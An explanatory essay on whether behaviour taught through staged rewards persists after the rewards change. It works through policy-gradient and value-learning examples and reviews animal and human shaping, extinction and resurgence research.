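# Whether behaviour taught by staged rewards persists when the rewards change

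## Staged rewards, and what it means for behaviour to persist

Shaping teaches a behaviour that a learner would hardly ever produce by chance. The trainer rewards a rough version until it is common, then rewards only something closer to the goal, and repeats this until the learner produces the full behaviour. The method goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained rats and pigeons with it from the 1930s. Engineers now train robots, game-playing programs and language models on rewards that change in stages. In these cases, the reward is a number that a program computes, and the learner is usually a neural network.

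Rewards usually change over time. An experimenter stops feeding the pigeon, a robotics team moves the goal, or a company that trained a language model to solve mathematics problems starts to score it on tone as well. Whether the earlier behaviour persists depends partly on the facts and partly on how we define persistence. A behaviour can disappear but leave a trace in the learner. It can also continue only because the learner is no longer being trained.

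### Agent, reward and policy

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn from rewards by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains its terms using an untrained thermostat. The thermostat is the agent, the thing that acts. At each moment it reads the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F (about 21°C), and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At first the policy chooses on or off with equal probability, and the temperature swings. Training raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward, so after many rounds the policy is something like "on below 70, off otherwise".

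A neural network's policy is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output, and reward affects behaviour only by changing those weights. Once a thermostat has been trained and installed, it switches the heater according to its policy, and nobody computes a reward.

The thermostat learned from its own switching. Researchers call this on-policy training, in which the learner trains on actions its current policy has just produced. The thermostat could instead have learned from another thermostat's log, or from a record of how a person set the dial. An on-policy learner gets no evidence about an action it never takes.

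### Four kinds of staging

A staged reward curriculum is a planned sequence of training stages that differ in what earns a reward. The simplest plan tightens a single criterion. A trainer might reward the thermostat for any temperature within 10 degrees of the target, then within 5, then within 2. *Sequential learning in the form of shaping* (Krueger, 2011), a doctoral thesis on staged training in neural networks, describes pigeons that learned to peck a small target while the experimenters shrank the area that earned a reward. The trainer must also decide how to raise the standard. An absolute threshold can leave a slow learner with almost no reward, but rewarding the best tenth of attempts, however poor they are, keeps the rewards coming.

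When the criterion tightens, some behaviour that was previously rewarded no longer is. In the traditional account that Krueger describes, shaping combines selective reward with extinction, the decline of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded. Extinction eliminates the rough early versions and makes behaviour more variable, so a better version is more likely to appear and be rewarded. A shaped behaviour has therefore already been through several small reward changes before anyone tests it with a large one.

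A trainer can also teach components separately and combine them afterwards. The thermostat might learn to run a heater in January and an air conditioner in July before it controls a house with both. The learner may lose one component while it practises only the other.

Helper rewards solve a different problem. A thermostat that switches at random in a freezing house may never reach the band around 70 degrees, and then it never earns the reward that it should learn from. The trainer can add a small payment for every degree of movement towards the target, and withdraw it once the room reaches the band reliably. Nobody wants that movement for its own sake, and a careless payment invites trouble, since the thermostat could collect it over and over by letting the room cool and warming it again. (A theorem specifies one form of helper reward that trainers can add or remove without altering which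 policy is best.)

The remaining kind of staging keeps the original reward and adds terms to it, such as a deduction for fuel once the room is warm. The added terms can change which behaviour earns the highest total reward. Makers of language models also stage rewards this way. According to Lambert's summary, DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with checkable answers, then mixed in rewards for general human preferences in a final stage.

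Supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples rather than rewards, can also be staged. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) describes a curriculum as a sequence of training criteria that starts with an easy one and ends with the one of interest, and names animal shaping as a precedent. In one experiment, a network saw squares, circles and equilateral triangles before it saw rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general. It made the fewest errors on the general shapes when it spent half the training time on the easy ones. Under the paper's formal definition, the weight on an example may rise during training but never fall, so the easy cases stay in the mix to the end. Staged rewards need not meet this condition. A trainer who withdraws a helper reward, or goes from heating to cooling, drops the earlier material altogether.

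### How a reward can change, and what can persist

A reward change is any change in what earns reward. The reward may stop, so that no temperature earns the thermostat a point. It may reverse, so that the thermostat earns a point only when the room is outside the old band. It may also move to another outcome, such as 60 degrees, or gain or lose terms.

These changes differ in which policy is best afterwards. If the reward reverses or moves, there is a better policy than the old one. If the reward stops, every policy gets the same reward. If a new term is added to the reward, the old policy may well still be the best. For example, if the trainer starts to deduct a little for fuel and the thermostat still keeps the room at 70 degrees, this may only show that the deduction was small.

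"Persist" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the behaviour continues after the trainer freezes the weights, which stops learning. A reward change cannot affect a frozen policy, so the behaviour must continue in familiar situations, and we learn nothing from observing that it does. Tests of a frozen policy are informative only when they put the agent in new situations.

Persistence can refer to performance while learning continues. The policy keeps training on the new reward, and researchers measure how much of the old behaviour is left after a given amount of training, or how long it takes to fall to some level. Extinction experiments in animals are of this type, because experimenters cannot switch off an animal's learning.

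A behaviour may also disappear and then be relearned in fewer trials than it first took. This faster relearning counts as a form of persistence because the learner must have kept something from the earlier training, even though its behaviour no longer showed it.

Finally, a behaviour may return later without being rewarded again. One form of this is renewal, which *Enhancing reinforcement learning models by including direct and indirect pathways* includes among its simulated tasks. The agent is first rewarded for going left at a 6 kHz tone in one context. It then meets the same tone in a second context, where going left earns nothing, and returns to the first context, where going left no longer earns a reward. Renewal occurs if the agent goes left again there. Researchers study renewal as a model of relapse into drug and alcohol use. In resurgence, a related form, an extinguished behaviour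 returns when the reward for its replacement gets worse or stops.

### Two actions, worked by hand

The simplest case that shows the mechanics has one situation and two actions, A and B. Training has given a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the policy now takes A with probability p. The log-odds of A, θ = ln(p/(1−p)), are useful to track. They are 0 at p = 0.5, about 4.6 at p = 0.99 and about 6.9 at p = 0.999.

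A policy-gradient learner adjusts its policy directly, in whatever direction raises the expected reward. With payoffs rA and rB, the expected reward is p·rA + (1−p)·rB. When θ rises a little, p rises at the rate p(1−p), so the expected reward rises at the rate p(1−p)(rA − rB). With a step size α, the expected update is

change in θ = αp(1−p)(rA − rB).

So the update depends on the gap between the payoffs and on p(1−p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes certain.

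Suppose first that the reward stops, so that neither action is rewarded. The gap between their rewards is then zero, so the expected update is zero and the policy stays where it was however long training continues. This differs from extinction in animals, where a learned behaviour fades once it is no longer rewarded. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that the expected gradient is zero whenever a policy has put all its probability on actions that give the same reward. Individual updates can still vary around zero, for example if the learner compares each reward with a running average that has not yet caught up with the change. These variations cancel on average, and Garg and colleagues show that in the standard method they also shrink towards zero as the policy approaches certainty.

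An entropy bonus can make a learned behaviour less likely even when no other reward acts against it. The bonus is an extra reward for randomness in the policy, which trainers commonly add to keep a learner exploring. With weight τ, it adds −ατθp(1−p) to the expected update, which always pushes the policy towards even odds. With no other reward, the policy drifts to chance, slowly at first because the update contains the same factor p(1−p). At p = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the push is about 22 times weaker than that from an alternative with a reward of 1.

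While A is still rewarded, the bonus reduces the reward the policy earns, because reward and bonus balance at θ = 1/τ. With τ = 0.2, the policy never chooses A much more than 99.3% of the time, although always choosing it would earn more. Garg and colleagues object more generally that such bonuses can change which policy is best.

If the rewards then reverse, so that choosing B earns 1 and choosing A earns 0, the expected update is −αp(1−p). Its size is 0.25α at p = 0.5 and 0.0099α at p = 0.99, about 25 times smaller. In the simplest version of the rule, this is because unrewarded trials change nothing and the learner earns a reward only when it takes B, which happens about once in a hundred trials at p = 0.99.

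The time back to even odds follows from the same formula. For small steps the update is close to a continuous rate, dθ/dt = −αp(1−p). Because p(1−p) equals 1/(e^θ + 2 + e^(−θ)), this rearranges to α dt = −(e^θ + 2 + e^(−θ)) dθ. Summing from the starting log-odds θ down to zero gives

αt = e^θ + 2θ − e^(−θ).

From p = 0.99, e^θ is 99 and θ is 4.595, so αt = 99 + 9.19 − 0.01, or about 108. From p = 0.999, αt = 999 + 13.81 − 0.001, or about 1,013.

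| Starting probability of A | First update, compared with even odds | Steps to even odds | The same with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 times smaller | 13/α | 133 |
| 0.99 | 25 times smaller | 108/α | 1,082 |
| 0.999 | 250 times smaller | 1,013/α | 10,128 |

Each extra nine in the trained probability multiplies the wait by about ten. For most of the wait, p changes little. Of the 108/α steps from 0.99, about 95/α pass before p falls to 0.9, so an experiment stopped halfway would show almost no change in behaviour. A smaller gap between the rewards makes the wait longer. If A is still rewarded with 0.9 and B with 1, every figure in the last two columns is ten times larger.

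The exact numbers depend on how the learner represents its choice. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, use the more common setup, where each action has its own adjustable score, or logit, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each logit then changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, which is its payoff minus the current average. With two actions, A's logit falls as fast as B's rises, so the log-odds move twice as fast and the waits halve, to about 54/α and 506/α, though they still grow about tenfold with each nine added to A's starting probability.

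A third action can make matters worse. In Mei and Osband's example, three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with 94% probability on the worst and 1% on the best. Ordinary policy gradient moved towards a wrong choice and needed over 7,000 iterations to get away from it. This happens because actions worse than the currently most likely one lower the average reward, which leaves the most likely action above average and increases its probability further. A simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) spent about 8 million iterations near a wrong choice. Both demonstrations start from a bad policy and involve no change of reward, but that makes no difference for this kind of learner, because its update depends only on current probabilities and current rewards.

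In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) changed the payoffs partway through a game. Their learner played matching pennies, in which it wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They compared softmax policy gradient with Hedge, an older algorithm that adds up what each action would have earned so far and favours the action with the largest total. They measured regret, which is how much less the learner earned than it would have by always playing the best single action in hindsight. Hedge's regret stayed almost constant however long the game was. Policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When the researchers added a third action that always lost, policy gradient's regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds.

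In this experiment both learners saw the reward every action would have earned in every round, so missing information about tails cannot explain the delay. Hennes and colleagues attribute the delay to the factor that scales each update by the action's probability. They removed the factor with a one-line change, and the new rule adapted quickly. In ordinary on-policy training, the factor reflects how often the learner tries the action.

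Mei and Osband address a different part of the problem by shrinking the updates from rare actions that do worse than average, so that these updates no longer reinforce the favoured action. For an idealised form of the method, they prove an upper bound on the escape time that grows with the logarithm of the initial odds against the best action. But the bound also includes the inverse of the total probability of all actions other than the favoured one, so a policy that is almost certain can still take a long time to change its choice.

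### A learner that stores values

Other learners keep a running estimate of each action's reward and choose by comparing the estimates. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* gives the standard update in a model of choice among three options. After each trial, the estimate for the chosen action moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received, and the other estimates do not change.

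With α = 0.1, an unrewarded action loses a tenth of its value on each trial, so after 22 trials its value is below a tenth of the original (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098). Suppose that the log-odds of choosing A are 4.6 times the difference between the values of A and B. With A at 1 and B at 0, the learner takes A 99% of the time. If all reward then stops, 22 unrewarded trials of A reduce the log-odds to about 0.45, and the learner takes A about 61% of the time. The policy-gradient learner would still take A 99% of the time after the same change.

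Comparing these 22 trials with the 1,082 in the table would prove little, because α multiplies different quantities in the two rules. The important difference is that a value learner responds to the absence of reward itself, whereas a policy-gradient learner responds, on average, only to a difference in reward between actions.

Value learners can also persist in an old behaviour. Suppose a learner always picks the action with the higher stored value, and B's value is 0. When the reward reverses, A's value falls towards 0 without reaching it, and B's value stays at 0 because the learner never tries B. So the learner keeps choosing A forever, even though B now gives a reward of 1. If it instead chooses at random on one trial in ten, it tries B about once in twenty trials. A single success raises B's value to 0.1, and A's value falls below that after 22 unrewarded trials, so the old behaviour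 lasts only a couple of dozen trials.

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* also includes an intermediate case, a model with perseveration. Perseveration is a tendency to repeat an action that grows each time the agent takes it, whatever the action earned. It helps sustain an unrewarded behaviour for as long as the agent keeps performing it. The two families of learner are also less distinct than the example suggests. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) argues that policy-gradient methods don't need stored values to act, but do need a representation of value to learn.

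After the same training and the same reward change, a behaviour can therefore persist indefinitely, fade within a few dozen trials, or seem fixed for a thousand steps and then collapse. The outcome depends largely on the learning rule and on whether the learner ever tries the alternative.

Staging cannot affect persistence in the two-action case, because the policy-gradient learner there has a single parameter, θ, and a θ of 4.6 is the same whether the trainer reached it in one stage or in ten. For the same reason, the learner cannot relearn faster than it first learned. Climbing from even odds to 0.99 takes 108/α steps, both the first time and after a full return to even odds. If staging does affect persistence, it must do so through something this learner lacks, such as shared weights, stored values or a memory of contexts. An experiment to detect the effect would have to bring a staged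 and an unstaged learner to the same level of performance before changing the reward. Otherwise a difference in p alone, say 0.999 against 0.99, could be mistaken for an effect of staging.

### Forgetting, and how far a policy has moved

A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so it can lose a behaviour even when the reward for it hasn't changed. Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of an earlier skill when training on something else overwrites the weights that carried it. Krueger recounts a 1989 example from the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen, who trained a network on the one-times table and then on the two-times table. The network abruptly lost the one-times table, whereas people tend to forget more gradually.

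A small extension of the two-action case shows how this happens. Suppose the log-odds of A are u + v in the kitchen and u + w in the hall, where u is a weight that both rooms share, and both sums start at 4.6. The agent then trains only in the hall, where B has begun to earn reward, until the log-odds there reach −4.6. Policy gradient moves u and w by equal amounts, so each falls by 4.6. The fall in u also lowers the log-odds in the kitchen to zero, so the probability of A there drops from 99% to 50%, even though the kitchen's reward has not changed and the agent has not trained there. Continuing to train in the kitchen, one of several methods for preventing forgetting, would have pushed u back up.

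Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one policy's action probabilities have moved from another's. It is the average, over actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the policy named first. Suppose a policy choosing between two actions took A 90% of the time and, after more training, takes it 50% of the time. With the old policy first, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. With the new policy first, it is 0.51. A move from 90% to 80% gives only 0.04 with the old policy first, and two identical policies give 0. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so Lambert treats "KL distance" as a colloquial name.

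Trainers of language models often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward, to keep the model close to the one they started from, called the reference model. This KL penalty affects persistence because it still applies when other rewards stop. It then pulls the policy towards the reference model, whereas an entropy bonus would pull it towards random choice. The penalty therefore helps preserve behaviour the reference model already had, but gradually removes behaviour learned later.

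Researchers also use KL divergence to predict forgetting during fine-tuning, the further training of a network that has already been trained. In the experiments of *RL's Razor* (2025), the divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model lost on earlier tasks. Lambert gives an R² of 0.96 for this relation, which would mean that divergence explained nearly all the variation in forgetting. On-policy methods reached the same performance on the new task with less divergence than training on a fixed set of examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less divergence and less forgetting with on-policy reinforcement learning, but there the correlation between the two was 0.52 across all models, methods and datasets, so divergence explained about 27% of the variation. Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements,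 since the evidence for the stronger relation comes mostly from synthetic tasks, while the weaker correlation is based on divergences estimated from 100 examples each.

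## Animals and people trained by shaping

Decades before anyone did so with neural networks, psychologists measured which learned behaviours persist when rewards change. Unlike the thermostat, the animals and people they studied had instincts before training, and the people also had language.

### Shaping a pigeon's peck

Skinner's usual example is a hungry pigeon trained to peck one spot on the wall of its cage. The trainer first gives food when the bird turns slightly towards the spot from anywhere in the cage. Once the bird turns often, the trainer withholds food until it also moves a little towards the spot. The trainer then rewards only positions nearer and nearer to the spot, then only a forward movement of the head, and finally only contact between the beak and the spot. In a passage from Chapter 6 of *Science and Human Behavior*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner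 compares this process to shaping a lump of clay. The finished figure may look entirely new, but we can trace it back to the original lump in steps as small as we like.

Some experiments support the traditional account of shaping, in which extinction makes behaviour more variable. In *Variability of response location for pigeons responding under continuous reinforcement, intermittent reinforcement*, Eckerman and Lanson recorded where pigeons pecked on a key ten inches wide. The pecks clustered together while every peck earned food, and spread out when the food stopped. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) list similar results in rats and humans, and call the rise in variation during extinction the best-established generalisation about variation. But they warn that training and extinction differ in several ways at once, including how much reward the animal gets and how fast it responds.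 Eckerman and Lanson's pigeons also varied more when food came less often, so variation can rise without a complete loss of reward.

In *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues (1980) tested different step sizes by moving the rewarded location back and forth along a ten-inch strip. Their target moved, whereas the one Krueger describes shrank. They tried steps from half an inch to three inches, and gave between 25 and 400 food rewards before each new step. Every step size worked, larger steps moved the pecking further, and giving fewer rewards before each step worked about as well as giving more. At the smallest and slowest setting, moving a peck nine inches would take 7,200 rewards, compared with 75 at the largest and fastest. They therefore recommend rapid and fairly large steps.

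The birds followed each of these small reward changes. But the experiment measured how quickly they began pecking in a new place, so it doesn't show whether a bird shaped in small steps would keep pecking longer once all food stopped.

### Animals that drifted while the food continued

Shaped behaviour can also break down when the rewards stay the same. Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied under Skinner, trained animals commercially for zoos, fairs and television. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures.

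The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. They first rewarded it for picking up a single coin, and it learned this easily. When they added the box, the raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. They then required two coins for each reward. The raccoon spent minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box, and it did this more and more, although the rubbing never earned food. The Brelands had to give up the display.

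"The Misbehavior of Organisms" (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes pigs trained to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. Each pig started with one coin close to the bank and worked up to four or five coins for each reward. At first the pigs ran back and forth eagerly, but over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and was not earning enough food to live on. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

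Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift. Raccoons rub and wash their food and pigs root for theirs, and the trained behaviour gave way to whichever food-getting pattern it resembled. Reward alone can't easily explain this, because the drifting animals worked harder for food that came later. In the two-action example, by contrast, the better-rewarded action could only become more likely. A common later explanation is that the coin had become a signal for food, and that animals tend to treat such signals as if they were food. Pigeons will peck a light that regularly comes before food, and they keep pecking it for thousands of trials even if each peck cancels the food.

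The failures sometimes began at a new stage. Chickens that had learned to knock a plastic capsule off a slide had no trouble while the capsules lay still, but when the capsules came rolling towards them, at least a fifth of the birds began to drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor. Since the new stage also introduced a moving object, which may look more like prey, we can't attribute the change to the staging itself. The Brelands were reporting on a business and ran no comparison group. Their cases show that drift happens and roughly what it looks like, but are little help in estimating how common it is.

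### When the food stops

In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957), Skinner describes the simplest reward change, which is stopping the reward. Each time a pigeon pecks a plastic disc, a food tray opens for about four seconds. If the experimenter disconnects the tray, the rate of pecking falls to its level before training or lower.

Pecking declines far more slowly if the bird was used to occasional reward. One pigeon had worked for a long time on a schedule that gave food once every 900 pecks. With the food tray disconnected, it pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours, or about 4.5 times a second. On the old schedule, those pecks would have earned 81 servings of grain. The value learner of the previous section would not persist like this, because one reward in 900 pecks would leave the stored value of a peck close to zero. The pigeon probably persisted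 because it had experienced long unrewarded runs in training, so the start of extinction seemed much the same. How easily a learner can tell that the reward has changed matters in most of the experiments that follow.

Persistence also depends on how closely the test resembles training. Skinner recounts an experiment by Norman Guttman, who rewarded pigeons for pecking a disc lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, then stopped the food and varied the colour. The birds pecked fastest at the original colour, and a change of ten nanometres lowered the rate considerably.

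Long training may itself make behaviour more persistent. Skinner remarks that after long exposure to one schedule, a steady rate of responding becomes hard to change, and that birds trained for a long time on an irregular ratio schedule still gave measurable extinction curves six years later. Psychologists often call such well-practised behaviour habit, meaning an action that continues even when the animal no longer wants what it produces. Skinner's examples don't show whether the length of training or the schedule was responsible, though, because these birds had both long training and infrequent reward.

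### Behaviour that comes back

An extinguished behaviour can return after a break alone, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, describe an earlier experiment in which university students clicked a mouse to destroy enemy vehicles on a screen. The students reached more than 100 clicks a minute, but their rate fell below 20 when clicking stopped working. Two days later they played the same game, still without reward, and clicked more than 40 times a minute.

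Resurgence requires a second behaviour. Experimenters usually produce resurgence in three phases: they reward a target behaviour, then reward only an alternative, and finally reward neither. In one experiment that Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues summarise, people pressed an on-screen button over 100 times a minute to earn points worth money. They stopped pressing it once only a different button earned points. When that button stopped earning points as well, they went back to the first one and pressed it about 40 times a minute, although it had not earned points since the first phase.

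Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues tested the combined effect of two causes of relapse, a delay and the loss of reward. Eighty students played a game in which they defended a beach from aircraft by clicking a key. One key worked for the first 12 trials, and only another worked for the next 24. The students then took a four-trial test in four equal groups: one after two days, one immediately but with neither key working, one with both changes, and one with neither change. Averaged over the test, students with both changes clicked the old key 19.7 times a minute. This was not statistically significantly different from 21.6, the sum of the rates for the delay alone and the loss of reward alone.

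The researchers conclude that the two effects add. With 20 students in a group, the experiment could easily miss a moderate departure from simple addition. Any clicking that would have happened without either change counts twice in the sum, so if the effects add exactly, the combined group should come out slightly below the sum, as it did. Other combinations may behave differently. In earlier experiments, a return to the original setting together with a loss of reward produced more of the old behaviour than the sum of the two separate effects.

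All of these returns are evidence against the idea that extinction erases what the learner knew. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues favour the view that extinction is further learning, in which the learner finds out that the behaviour is not rewarded under the current circumstances. In this view, the new learning is tied to those circumstances, which a delay, a new room or the loss of the alternative reward can each change.

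### The behavioural momentum equation

Resurgence matters in treating children who hurt themselves or others. In functional communication training, a therapist teaches the child to hand over a picture card to get a toy or attention, and no longer gives them in response to destructive behaviour. The treatment usually works quickly. But if a parent is on the telephone and doesn't respond to the card for a while, the destructive behaviour may return.

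Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018), in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, use an equation that treats behaviour like a moving object. The rate of the behaviour plays the part of velocity. The part of mass goes to the rate of reward in that setting, which makes the behaviour harder to stop. The equation is

Bt/B0 = 10^[−t(c + d·r + p·Ra)/√(r + Ra)].

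B0 is the average rate of the target behaviour before treatment, and Bt is its rate at time t after its reward stops. The target used to earn rewards at rate r, and the alternative earns them at rate Ra during treatment. Three constants describe what slows the target behaviour: c is the effect of breaking the link between the behaviour and its reward, d is how noticeable the loss of reward is, and p is how strongly the alternative reward suppresses the target.

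Both reward rates appear under the square root, and raising either one makes the exponent smaller and the behaviour more persistent. Momentum theory attributes this to Pavlovian pairing, in which every reward strengthens the association between the room and reward, whichever behaviour earned it. Rewarding use of the card therefore suppresses destructive behaviour at first but makes it more persistent later.

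Suppose that a child's destructive behaviour earned 50 rewards an hour before treatment, and that the card now earns 50 an hour. For illustration, let c = 1, d = 0.002 and p = 0.05, and count t in sessions. In the fifth session of treatment, the exponent is −5 × (1 + 0.1 + 2.5)/√100 = −1.8, so the destructive behaviour occurs at 10^−1.8, or about 1.6%, of its original rate. In the sixth session, the card stops earning rewards. The suppressing term p·Ra drops out, but Ra stays under the square root because the past rewards have already strengthened the behaviour. The exponent becomes −6 × 1.1/10 = −0.66, and the behaviour rises to about 22% of its original rate.

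| Change to the example | Fifth session (or last of treatment) | Next session, with no reward for the card |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 22% |
| No card at all, only extinction | 17% | 12% |
| Card earns 350 rewards an hour | 0.002% | 47% |
| Destructive behaviour had earned 14 an hour | 0.6% | 17% |
| Treatment lasts 20 sessions | under 0.001% | 0.5% |

So the equation implies that a generous treatment suppresses the destructive behaviour most but leaves the largest relapse. It also suggests three remedies: rewarding the destructive behaviour less often before treatment, rewarding the card less often, and treating for longer. Fisher and colleagues combined all three for four children with autism, aged 3 to 16, and also gave each child the usual treatment for comparison. The combined version reduced relapse when the card no longer earned rewards, but the study could not show which remedy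 was responsible.

### Resurgence as Choice

A rival account treats the return of an old behaviour as an ordinary choice between options whose values have changed. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025) describe its current form in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*. In this model, the learner values each option by averaging its rewards over past sessions, giving recent sessions more weight. The weight of a session t sessions ago is proportional to 1/t^c, and the exponent c is larger for options rewarded at a higher rate.

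An old behaviour can regain some of its share of the total value without being rewarded again. Suppose that c is 1, and that a rat had two sessions of reward for a target lever, then two equally generous sessions for an alternative lever. From the most recent session to the oldest, the weights are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the target has 28% of the total value. After one more session with no reward on either lever, the weights of the rewarded sessions fall to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the target has 35%. Both levers have lost value, but the alternative has lost more because its advantage came from its rewards being more recent.

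The rate of the target behaviour, BT, then follows from the two values, VT for the target and VA for the alternative:

BT = k·VT/(VT + d1·VA + d0/A).

The constant k converts values into presses per minute. A grows with the total value of both options, so richer options make the animal more active overall. The terms d1 and d0 represent what the animal has learned to infer from the presence or absence of rewards. While the alternative is rewarded, the animal can infer that the target isn't, and d1 shifts behaviour towards the alternative. When rewards for the alternative have stopped, an experienced animal may have learned that nothing else is rewarded either, and d0 then shifts its behaviour towards pressing neither lever. The momentum equation has no term for this last kind of learning.

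Shahan and colleagues tested how rats respond to different amounts of time with the alternative reward turned off during treatment. They first trained 49 rats to press a target lever for 25 sessions, by the end of which the rats pressed it about 47 times a minute. In the 13 treatment sessions that followed, only the other lever could earn them food. One group could earn food in every session. For the other four groups, every second session was without food from either lever. These sessions lasted 5, 15 or 30 minutes, or grew from 5 minutes to 30 in steps of 5. All the rats then had seven sessions without food.

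Rats that had always been able to earn food returned strongly to the target lever, as did rats with 5-minute off sessions, and the two groups did not reliably differ. Off sessions of 15 minutes reduced the relapse, and off sessions of 30 minutes or of increasing length left no statistically significant increase in target presses. The groups did not differ in total target presses during treatment. These results are encouraging for therapists, but they come from rats pressing levers for food pellets.

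The group with progressively longer off sessions is especially relevant here because it experienced the loss of a reward in stages. However, its low relapse is little evidence about the effect of staging, because its off sessions averaged 17.5 minutes, slightly more than the 15-minute group's, and it relapsed about as little as expected from that average. Shahan and colleagues note that a proper test would need a group with the same average and no escalation.

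Resurgence as Choice accounted for 94% of the variation in the rats' pressing, with five adjustable constants fitted to 205 data points. It was fitted after the results were known, on the assumption that the signalling effect grows in proportion to the length of the off sessions. It also missed some details, such as how much the rats with 5-minute off sessions returned to the target lever during those sessions.

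### Four remedies in 24 children

Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026) directly tested the three remedies from the momentum equation in *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*. They brought together 24 data sets from children treated for destructive behaviour, including the four from 2018. Each child was treated both with and without a remedy, in differently coloured rooms, and then had sessions in which the card stopped working. Three children barely relapsed in either condition, which left 21 for the analysis. The table gives the number of children who relapsed less with the remedy, and the median reduction.

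| Remedy | Relapse as a share of the earlier rate | Relapse in acts per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Less reward for destructive behaviour before treatment | 6 of 6, 67% less | 3 of 6, 10% less |
| Less reward for the card | 1 of 3, 97% more | 1 of 3, 48% more |
| Longer treatment | 4 of 6, 47% less | 4 of 6, 37% less |
| All three together | 6 of 6, 64% less | 4 of 6, 32% less |

The two columns differ because children's rate of destructive behaviour before treatment was often higher when rewards were infrequent, so a relapse of the same size is a smaller share of that rate. One boy, Owen, did better with the remedy when relapse was measured as a share of his earlier rate, but his actual rate, which a parent would care about, was 11 destructive acts a minute with the remedy and 9.8 without it.

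Mitteer and colleagues ran no significance tests because each group had so few children, but they conclude that momentum theory is an imperfect guide and suggest that clinicians look to choice-based accounts. The result for longer treatment is especially hard to reconcile with the equation, which in the worked example predicted that longer treatment would cut relapse from 22% to 0.5%. A follow-up with a much wider range of treatment lengths also found no consistent effect.

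The quality of the reward matters as well as its rate. In *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding*, Romani (2025) had three children press buttons on a tablet, once for an activity they loved and once for one they cared little about. When all rewards stopped, one boy, Diego, pressed the old button 42 times a minute after working for YouTube videos and 5 times a minute after working for LEGO. The difference was much smaller for one girl, Tilly, who pressed it 7.1 times a minute after working for her favourite activity and 4.5 times after working for the other. With the favourite activity, she had also kept pressing the old button about 8 times a minute while it was unrewarded, so her result is better described as persistence than as a return of the behaviour. Both theories are consistent with these results, because the favourite activity had rewarded both buttons.

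There is also some evidence that withdrawing a reward in stages helps prevent relapse. Kranak, Falligant and colleagues (2025), in *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice*, searched ten journals and found only seven treatments that researchers had planned with either theory. In one of them, people whose alternative reward shrank in regular steps showed little problem behaviour. In a second experiment from the article that reported this treatment, larger cuts early in treatment produced more relapse. Resurgence as Choice predicts both results, because a small cut leaves the alternative with most of its value.

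### Does it matter how the behaviour was taught?

The experiments so far compare schedules of reward, and all of their learners found out by experience which behaviour was rewarded. People can also be told what to do. If shaping affects persistence, comparing shaped and instructed people after the rewards change might show it.

Most of these comparisons rely on the difference between two kinds of schedule. A ratio schedule gives a reward after some number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. An interval schedule rewards the first press after some period, so extra presses are largely wasted. Rats press faster on ratio schedules even when both schedules give rewards equally often. According to *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* (Pérez, Aitken and colleagues, 2018), the usual explanation is that interval schedules tend to reward presses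 that follow a pause, though some data contradict it.

Matthews, Shimoff and colleagues (1977), in *Uninstructed human responding*, paired students in separate rooms. One student in each pair pressed a telegraph key on a ratio schedule, and the other on an interval schedule that copied the times at which the first had earned rewards. Like the rats, students taught by shaping pressed faster on the ratio schedule. In some pairs, when the experimenters swapped the schedules, the students' rates swapped within a single session. When an experimenter had shown students how to press, the schedule did not reliably affect their rates. The teaching method was not the only factor, because the schedule's effect was also unreliable when points arrived automatically instead of through a second button.

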